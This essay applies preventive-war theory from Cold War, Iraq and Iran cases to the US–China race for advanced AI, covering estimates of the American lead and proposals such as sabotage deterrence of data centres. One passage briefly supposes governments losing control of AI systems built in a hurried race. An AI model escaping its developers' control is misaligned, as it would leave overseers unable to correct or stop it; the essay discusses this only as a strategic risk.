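In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Even without atomic bombs of its own, the Soviet Union could have retaliated by overrunning western Europe, where allied troops were too weak to stop its army.

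American officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949.

The mistake mattered because the American stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949. As long as officials expected the monopoly to last several more years, they could expect to be stronger later, which gave them the same reason to wait as a rising state.

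### Who wanted a preventive war?

The idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945, according to the military historian Gentile. But attacking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders often advocated it in cryptic terms. The public record may therefore understate how much support preventive war had.

Groves wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, urged the American ambassador in London to force a showdown with the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

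The Soviet test made the argument more urgent. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned his speech. A week later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases if ordered to. Truman made his remark about the "weapons of dictators" in a broadcast that same week.

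Trachtenberg doubted that the war of 1914 was a deliberate preventive war, but he took American thinking about preventive war against the Soviet Union more seriously. In a 1988–89 article whose title calls the American lead "a wasting asset", he argued that such thinking went well beyond a few outspoken officers and was present in the Air Force, in Congress and among journalists and scientists. He also found that the changing nuclear balance affected when officials were willing to take risks. In the winter of 1950–51 they thought the United States was too weak for a showdown and wanted to avoid one while it rearmed. By 1953, with rearmament well advanced, they were more willing to escalate the war in Korea.

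Trachtenberg's evidence supports Levy's claim that fear of decline can influence policy without determining it. The evidence doesn't show that any president came close to ordering an attack.

### Why the United States held back

Officials examined preventive war in NSC-68, a secret strategy paper that also contained the forecast in the table above. Paul Nitze of the State Department led the team that drafted it between February and April 1950. *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of Nitze, reports that he thought the prospect of war "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team nevertheless rejected the idea. They thought atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender, that the Soviet Union could still seize most or all of Eurasia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They proposed a huge rearmament programme instead, because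 they feared the Soviet Union would have enough bombs by 1954 to devastate the United States in a surprise attack.

President Eisenhower faced the same choice when the United States was much better able to fight. In 1953 it had about ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union, whose bombers could reach most American cities only on one-way flights. But in August the Soviets tested their first thermonuclear device. In his letter about the cost of deterrence, Eisenhower also wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger.

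General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that preventive war would violate the principles on which the country was founded. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what anyone would do after winning, when everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok would be in ruins, starving and without a government. By the end of the year, his government's basic policy paper ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke a war.

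American leaders never had a good moment to attack the Soviet Union. While only the United States had atomic bombs, it had too few to win. By the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic bombs against western Europe and perhaps some American cities.

The moral objection is hard to weigh for the same reason. Officials probably meant it, since they raised it in secret papers, where they had less need to impress the public. But they also faced a practical obstacle at every stage, so we can't tell whether principle alone would have stopped them.

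Copeland's theory can explain this outcome. The United States had a far larger economy than the Soviet Union and could expect to keep that lead, so losing the monopoly was not the deep, irreversible decline that he thinks leads to war. He would expect the United States to take a hard line, which it did by rearming. However, his theory also treats a bipolar system as dangerous when the leading state foresees decline, so if the United States had attacked in 1949, his followers would surely have counted the case as a success.

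### Berlin and Cuba

Copeland writes about the early Cold War mainly to explain its crises. In 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin as the Western powers prepared to turn their zones of Germany into a state. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev renewed his threat to end Western rights in Berlin, as East Germany was losing workers to the West through the city. Copeland argues that Soviet leaders both times expected their position to worsen and accepted some risk of war to prevent it. The blockade also shows that the American atomic monopoly was a weak threat, since Stalin acted before he had a bomb of his own.

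In 1962 the United States had about 25,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, few of which could reach America. The American lead in long-range missiles was growing, and an American official had said so publicly in 1961. Khrushchev then secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States. He wanted both to narrow the American lead and to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and historians disagree about which aim mattered more.

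President Kennedy learned about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. Copeland argues that American leaders accepted a risk of major war because they expected to be in a weaker position once the missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy's advisers paid close attention to how soon that would be, which fits Copeland's argument.

But recordings of Kennedy's meetings with his advisers show that they disagreed about whether the missiles mattered militarily. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance, while the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy worried that doing nothing would invite further challenges, because he had publicly warned the Soviets in September not to send such weapons. His worry was a fear of decline only if we count credibility as a form of power,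 and Copeland's theory is about military power.

The Cuban missile crisis is also too easy a test of Copeland's theory, because both sides feared decline. Khrushchev feared that the American lead in missiles would grow, and Kennedy feared that it would shrink. The theory therefore fits whether the dangerous phase began with the Soviet shipments or with the American blockade. The case would count against Copeland only if the state that began that phase had been confident about the future, and few governments in an arms race are.

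Kennedy's choice of a blockade is more informative. His air force commanders wanted to bomb the missile sites, but one of them told him that even a large attack would probably destroy at most 90 percent of the known missiles. Any that survived might have hit American cities. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

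The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced the prospect of nuclear war believed that dominance was achievable or safe. The paper advocates against current American weapons plans, but Kennedy's behaviour fits this conclusion well. He had seven or eight times as many nuclear weapons as Khrushchev, but did not want to risk an attack without knowing how many Soviet weapons would survive it.

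### China, 1963–64

An attack on a few laboratories and factories is much less risky than a major war, so we might expect leaders to attempt it more readily. The United States considered such an attack on China in 1963, when it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons and China had none. Kennedy was alarmed enough to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out Khrushchev about the Chinese programme and possible action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

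Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would hardly change the balance and that China was unlikely to use it unless attacked first. A raid would delay the programme without ending it, and China might retaliate against American allies or bases in Asia. American intelligence analysts also had an incomplete picture of the programme. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium from a plant they thought was not yet ready.

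On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone. China tested its bomb a month later. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing, and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union. Leaders in 1964 could not have known this would happen, but uncertainty about a rival's intentions includes the chance that they will improve.

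### Iraq, 1981

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Levy classes as preventive, is the best-known attack of this kind. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s bombed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Iraq had a larger population and army, but Israel had the better air force and almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Iraq was also fighting Iran, so Israel had less reason than usual to fear retaliation.

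Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, was sure that Iraq wanted a bomb and that Israel could not safely destroy the reactor once it was running. Others were less certain about the danger. French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited it, so it would have been hard to produce plutonium there unnoticed.

The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that the weapons effort had lacked direction before 1981. After the raid, Saddam Hussein launched a larger, secret effort based on enriching uranium. Defenders of the raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that it might have had one if it had also had the reactor. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 is a clearer success, since Syria did not retaliate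 and, as far as anyone knows, did not rebuild.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme was larger, more dispersed and better protected. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran could produce enough bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon in three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. After the strikes, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year. This implies a delay of about six months, far less than the two years some American officials claimed at the time.

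These estimates measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb if it decided to, and both American intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, think it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. In October 2026, sixteen months after the first strikes, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). The practical delay may therefore be much longer than six months, possibly because of the damage or fear of further attacks, or because Iran never decided to build a bomb.

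The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. But Tulsi Gabbard, his director of national intelligence, said in written testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (Hall and Schneid 2026, *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes*). Grossi had also said in early March that he had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

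However, Jewish Insider (2026) reports that John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told the same Senate hearing that Iran was continuing its nuclear and missile development. A day later Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, told a House committee that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild. This evidence supports a fear about Iran's future capability, but not a two-week deadline. Even if Trump had been right about the deadline, the attack would have been preventive rather than preemptive.

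Two months of war did not change the intelligence estimate, according to the Miami Herald. American forces had concentrated on conventional targets and Iran's leadership, although Israel hit several nuclear sites. Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks the killing of Iranian scientists may have set the programme back more than estimated, because it destroyed practical know-how.

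The uranium is hard to destroy from the air. Most of it is probably underground at Isfahan, and Iran stores it in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). American officials have considered sending ground troops to take it, which would be far riskier than bombing.

Iran had no nuclear weapons, but before the war it had between 2,500 and 6,000 ballistic missiles (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). It retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Arab states that host American bases and by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The price of oil rose from about $67 a barrel to more than $100 at times. Attacks on a weaker state's nuclear programme can grow into a regional war, though no other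 great power joined this one.

The strikes have also made it harder to know what Iran is doing. Inspectors planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Debs and Monteiro argue that suspicion of secret arming can lead to war. If so, an attack that drives out inspectors can create a reason for another attack.

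An agreement could reduce this uncertainty. A draft American–Iranian memorandum of June 2026 required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But American strikes continued in July, and intelligence analysts did not expect them to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). The two governments were negotiating again in November.

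### What does the ability to retaliate change?

The attacker or would-be attacker was stronger in all of these cases, but the expected retaliation varied a great deal.

| Target | Attacked? | How certain did the threat look? | What retaliation was likely? | Delay to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | No | Certain to get the bomb, but the date was unclear | Invasion of western Europe, later atomic attack | None |
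| China, 1963–64 | No | Test expected soon, intentions unclear | Attacks on American allies or bases in Asia | A raid might have gained a few years |
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Disputed | Little | Disputed |
| Iran, June 2025 | Yes | Close to being able to build a bomb, no known decision to do so | Missile attacks | About six months by American estimates, perhaps longer |
| Iran, 2026 | Yes | Disputed, even within the American government | Missile attacks, disruption of oil supplies | No measurable change by May |

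Fear of retaliation seems to explain who attacked better than certainty about the threat, although five cases can't prove much. Certainty doesn't explain it, because the United States was surer that the Soviet Union and China would get the bomb than anyone could be about Iraq, yet it attacked neither. The feared retaliation need not be nuclear. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor, but North Korean artillery could have caused enormous casualties in Seoul.

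Nuclear retaliation is much harder to accept. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Suppose a state has 20 weapons and its enemy has an independent 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The enemy has only a 12 percent chance of destroying all 20. If its chance against each weapon rises to 99 percent, its chance of destroying them all rises to 82 percent, but this falls to 13 percent if the defender then builds up to 200 weapons. So even a huge advantage in numbers may not make a first strike safe.

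The threat of such retaliation removes most of the reason for preventive war, because patient states in Powell's model would not fight a war that destructive. A state with a second-strike capability also has less reason to fear decline, because a stronger rival would risk its own cities by trying to conquer it.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union's economy was stagnating, it had only one great-power rival, and its military strength was roughly equal to that rival's. Copeland's theory implies a serious danger of preventive war under these conditions. Mikhail Gorbachev instead cut the armed forces and gave up control of eastern Europe. His own ideas about security mattered too, but he could safely act on them partly because his country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Copeland can reply that leaders who care about survival would never choose a war that neither side was likely to survive.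 That is reasonable, but it means that his theory predicts few major wars between states that can both retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The danger of preventive war should be greatest before a rival can reliably retaliate. A leader who expects the rival to gain that ability has a deadline for attacking, much as German generals did with Russia's railways. The deadline does not make an attack inevitable, since American leaders let it pass with both the Soviet Union and China. A state may also later lose its ability to retaliate. American and Soviet officials never fully accepted that they would always be vulnerable to each other, and both governments kept looking for new weapons and strategies to end that vulnerability. If one of them had found a reliable way to destroy the other's forces, the motive for preventive war could have returned, especially for the state that expected to lose its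 ability to retaliate.

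## Would a state that leads in AI strike before its lead ends?

The Cold War rivals never found a reliable way to destroy each other's nuclear forces, but some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to provide one. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. American companies have the most capable models today, and Chinese companies are not far behind. If a lead in AI is as valuable as these writers think, the prospect of losing it might give American leaders the same motive that Copeland attributes to German leaders in 1914. But a state can be losing its lead in AI without being in decline.

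### Is the AI leader declining?

A state whose AI lead is shrinking is losing an advantage, much as the United States did when its atomic monopoly ended. It is a declining state only to the extent that its military power depends on AI. If its AI lead falls from twelve months to three while its economy and armed forces grow faster than its rival's, it may still be rising overall.

If the lead is growing, the leader has the same reason to wait as any other rising state. It might eventually use its strength to coerce its rivals, but that would not be preventive war. Its rivals, however, would have reason to fear decline as the lead grew.

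Copeland's theory applies best to a state that still has the strongest armed forces while a rival overtakes it in AI. The United States would be in this position if China pulled ahead in AI before it matched American military power.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for how the race might lead to preventive war. They consider such a war unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. That ranking fits Copeland's view that the danger comes from strong states that expect to lose their lead. But it rests on hypothetical scenarios, and the United States does not have an AGI monopoly to preserve.

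### How large is the American lead?

Most public estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so an estimate depends partly on how long ago the last one was released.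 Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the measure reflects differences between open and closed releases as well as between countries.

Estimates for hacking, the ability with the most obvious military use, are mostly higher. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by Barry at the research group Epoch AI, examined GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI had also tested another Chinese model in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

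| Source | Model and date in 2026 | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4, April | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, July | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December | General | About 3 months |

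The rows come from different tests, so comparing them exaggerates how fast the gap is closing. UK AISI's own comparison is better evidence. It found a lag in hacking of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla favours open models, and a small change in either doubling time would move that date considerably.

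The American lead therefore seems to be short and probably shrinking. But public scores can misstate it in both directions.

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of seventeen benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. The choice of test also affects rankings. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that in October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro outranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index. But when Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, a joint British and American test found it "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking.

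A more basic problem is that companies don't release everything they have. Raschka warns that they may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Suppose the public gap between an American and a Chinese company is three months. If the American company had kept its model private for six months before release and the Chinese company for one month, the real gap would be eight months. If the American company had waited one month and the Chinese company three, the real gap would be one month.

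Companies in both countries have held abilities back. Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated hacking tools by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that five months later Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind and was open to everyone. Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing it, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The released version may therefore understate what the company can do.

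An American leader who wanted to act before the lead ended would thus have trouble knowing when it would end. Intelligence agencies may know more than the public, but the CIA predicted that the first Soviet atomic test would come years later than it did.

### Do Copeland's conditions hold?

Copeland's first condition is military superiority. The United States has the strongest conventional forces, but better AI adds to their strength only once they can use it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it both brought a sudden leap in military ability, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and undermined nuclear deterrence. Without both, the AI leader would face a rival that it could perhaps beat in a conventional war but could not safely attack.

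The next condition is that decline must look deep and hard to stop. Losing a lead of a few months does not meet this condition, because the state that falls behind can hire researchers, build data centres and copy its competitor's methods. The loss looks more like a power oscillation, which Copeland would expect to lead to hard-line policies, not a war.

A state losing its lead would expect a much deeper decline if AI began to do most AI research, because whoever reached that point first might improve its systems too quickly for anyone to catch up. RAND (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the lead would be permanent. It compares the contest to a pentathlon, in which developing the technology is only one event and others include adopting AI in the economy and the armed forces. Accidents and misuse could also offset much of the benefit. On this view, a state that fell behind in developing AI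 could still do better later by being more resilient.

AI may also change what counts as potential power. China has about four times as many people as the United States, which gives American leaders some reason to expect long-term decline. If machines can do the work of engineers and factory workers, chips and electricity will matter more than population, and an American lead in AI would make that decline less certain. A leader who already feared China's size might therefore care more about keeping an AI lead of a few months than its length would seem to justify.

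Polarity is harder to judge. Copeland thinks a declining state in a bipolar system may attack even when its rival is about as strong. In AI the world looks bipolar, because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the most capable models. But Russia's nuclear arsenal is about as large as America's, and Russia would probably still have it after an American–Chinese war, which makes the world look less bipolar to anyone planning one.

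On today's evidence, the theory predicts that the leading state would take a hard line. It would predict war only if that state's leaders came to believe that a rival was about to gain a lasting advantage and that force could prevent it. Their beliefs may matter more than the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive American response. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their decisions, but these participants had the same facts and disagreed because they had different expectations of AGI.

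### The case for using a temporary lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such statements under the name "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI that automates AI research would widen the lead, and the leader could then use its better AI to design new weapons and defences. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states, and it could use force or threats to shut down their AI projects.

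Suppose two countries' AI improves by 1 unit a month and one country is three months, or 3 units, ahead. The leader's AI then learns to do research and speeds up the leader's progress tenfold. When the other country reaches the same point three months later, the leader is 30 units ahead. This is why Aschenbrenner thinks months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far better.

But the follower is still only three months behind. If it has as many chips and factories, it can match each of the leader's inventions three months later. If a new weapon takes both countries a year to build, the leader will have it for three months before its rival does. In that time the leader must check that the weapon works, decide to use it and succeed. A lead of months may be too short for this unless the leader can slow its rival down.

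Nuclear weapons make the task even harder. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, targeting and missile defence to overcome them, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Fearon, the bargaining theorist, argues instead that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Nobody can test such an attack under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

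Fearon is probably right if the attacker has to destroy the weapons one by one, since a few would likely survive. But a single cyberattack on the enemy's command system could in principle disable them all at once, so the dispute depends largely on whether such an attack is possible. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* doubts that it is, because states can thoroughly isolate their command systems. It also expects that an AI takeoff lasting months or years would give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected breakthrough might not.

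In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers. If it could not, a leader that attacked to protect its lead would risk nuclear war for an advantage that might not last.

### What if Beijing drew ahead?

*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an essay in TIME, argues that if China were ahead of American laboratories and close to AI that can improve itself, Washington might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. The essay accompanied a strategy paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who propose that states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

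This is a preventive motive in Levy's sense. It is also a response to the kind of decline that Copeland considers dangerous, because the essay assumes that China's advantage would be insurmountable. But a cyberattack on a data centre is much smaller than a major war, and a government might choose it because it hoped to avoid one. The United States decided not to bomb China's nuclear facilities in 1964, which shows that even a limited attack can look too risky, especially if it would only delay the rival.

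American government documents have been less specific than the essay, which describes what its authors think a government might do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win the race. Neither document proposes attacking a rival. Katzke and Futerman thought in late 2024 that most American policymakers still wanted a general technological advantage over China, a much looser aim than being first to superintelligence.

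In practice, Washington has relied mainly on trade policy. It has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions are a hard-line policy in Copeland's sense, and Washington adopted them while the United States was ahead.

### Could the leader keep its lead without force?

Export controls can slow the follower directly. In the example above, the two countries stayed three months apart because they had the same number of chips. If the follower had half as many, it might progress more slowly, and the lag would grow. The TIME essay recommends that the United States track chips almost as closely as uranium. Controls do much less harm than war, but they can give the country under them a reason to fear decline, as the American oil embargo did in Japan in 1941. They may also make it more tempting to attack Taiwan, where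 companies manufacture most of the advanced chips that America uses.

The leader can also try to develop AI faster. This avoids a direct confrontation, but Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, warns that companies and countries in a race cut corners on safety. A government might then lose control of the systems it had built to protect itself. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put less effort into winning the race. They want it to make its AI systems more resilient and learn to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can cope whoever develops AGI first. If this worked, falling behind would be less frightening and the motive for preventive war would weaken.

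In theory, states could lose less by agreeing to hold back than by any of these. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Katzke and Futerman disagree with this ranking. They think mutual restraint would be better than racing alone, even for the likely winner, because a state that raced alone would risk provoking an attack, losing control of its AI and giving a few people at home enormous power. If mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone 3, a state should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. That would require a lot of trust between the United States and China, so Katzke and Futerman want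 an agreement each side can verify.

They think verification could work because a superintelligence project would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, are less hopeful about arms control for AI in general, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to see many of each state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI recognizable.

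Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts limits on the spread of the technology. China might well prefer this to a hopeless contest. But the offer has the same commitment problem as any rising state's promise, and Chinese leaders would know this while they could still act.

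## Would rivals attack a state that was pulling ahead in AI?

Chinese leaders could try to stop the American AI projects by sabotage or force instead of relying on an American promise. Most writers assume that China would face this choice because American companies are ahead. China would then be acting against a militarily stronger state, whereas Copeland usually expects the strongest state to attack.

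### Can a state that never led fear decline?

Any state that expects to be weaker against a particular rival later, as Japan did in 1941, can have Levy's preventive motive, even if it has never been in the lead. AI could make this fear unusually strong because the loser might end up so far behind.

The extreme case of pulling ahead is gaining a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines this as a state's ability to get the outcomes it wants through every kind of power, military or otherwise, and to keep that position indefinitely. The state would also have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it could bear. Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AI could achieve this against a nuclear power, but a rival might fear it anyway. They call the worst use of such an advantage "trampling", which means threatening another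 country's survival.

In the bargaining models, a declining state has more reason to fight the longer it expects its loss to last. Suppose a weak state has a 20 percent chance of winning a war today and no chance later. The winner takes a prize worth 1 in every period, and the war would do the weak state damage worth 0.1. In the two-period example based on Fearon's model, fighting today is worth 0.3 to the weak state, and its rival can easily offer more. If ten periods follow today's instead of one, fighting is worth 2.1, but the most its rival can offer today is still 1. So even a weak state may prefer war if it expects a total and permanent loss. But a war between nuclear powers would do far more damage than the example assumes. If the damage equaled three periods' prizes, fighting would be worth less than nothing to the weak state.

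Copeland's theory fits China's position only in part. Chinese leaders who believed that AI would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would expect an irreversible decline, as deep as any state could suffer. They would lack military superiority, but Copeland allows a declining state to attack even when it is weaker, if the system is bipolar. China's rise by most other measures for decades is a bigger mismatch with the theory, because Copeland expects a rising state to wait. For the theory to predict an attack, China's leaders would have to believe that losing in AI would cancel all their other gains.

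A state behind in AI would also have a narrower aim than Copeland's attacker. It would only need to stop a project, not defeat its rival, so Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor may be a closer precedent than either of Germany's wars.

Russia may have even more reason to act than China, as IAPS's Oscar Delaney points out, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. China has some reason to wait, since it can hope to stay a few months behind and catch up. Without that hope, Russia would lose little by ending the race.

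### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In a 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the best-known account of how rivals would respond. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They argue that a superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not its makers controlled it, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. A government that expected sabotage would have much less reason to try to build one.

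Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think states are already close to this situation because AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. The most advanced projects need data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have poor security against foreign spies, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

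Possible attacks range from covert sabotage of a model's training, to open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. States already use cyberattacks against one another in peacetime, while bombing a data centre in a rival's territory would normally be an act of war. But the American government said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Data centres have also been bombed already. Iran hit Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

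Hendrycks and Khoja call such sabotage "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Levy's terms it would usually be preventive, since the attacker would fear something the rival had not yet built. Under mutual assured destruction, a state faces retaliation only if it uses its nuclear weapons, however many it owns, whereas under MAIM the attack comes before the dangerous system exists. Each state therefore has to keep watching the others and judging how close they are to building one.

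To make this safer, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments tell one another which kinds of AI development would provoke sabotage, and how they would escalate if a warning failed. They also recommend that governments let others verify what their data centres are doing, and avoid protecting the centres so heavily that sabotage becomes impossible. The last recommendation is unusual because a state that followed it would leave its most valuable technology open to attack. The reasoning is that a rival has less reason to attack a project now if it could still stop the project later.

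### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival stops it. Suppose a government values success at 1 and having no project at 0. If it would lose only the project to sabotage, it should go ahead even if it thinks sabotage is 90 percent likely. If it would also lose 0.5 through wasted investment and other damage, it should give up once the chance of sabotage passes two-thirds. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a state only if having its project sabotaged would leave it worse off than never starting one.

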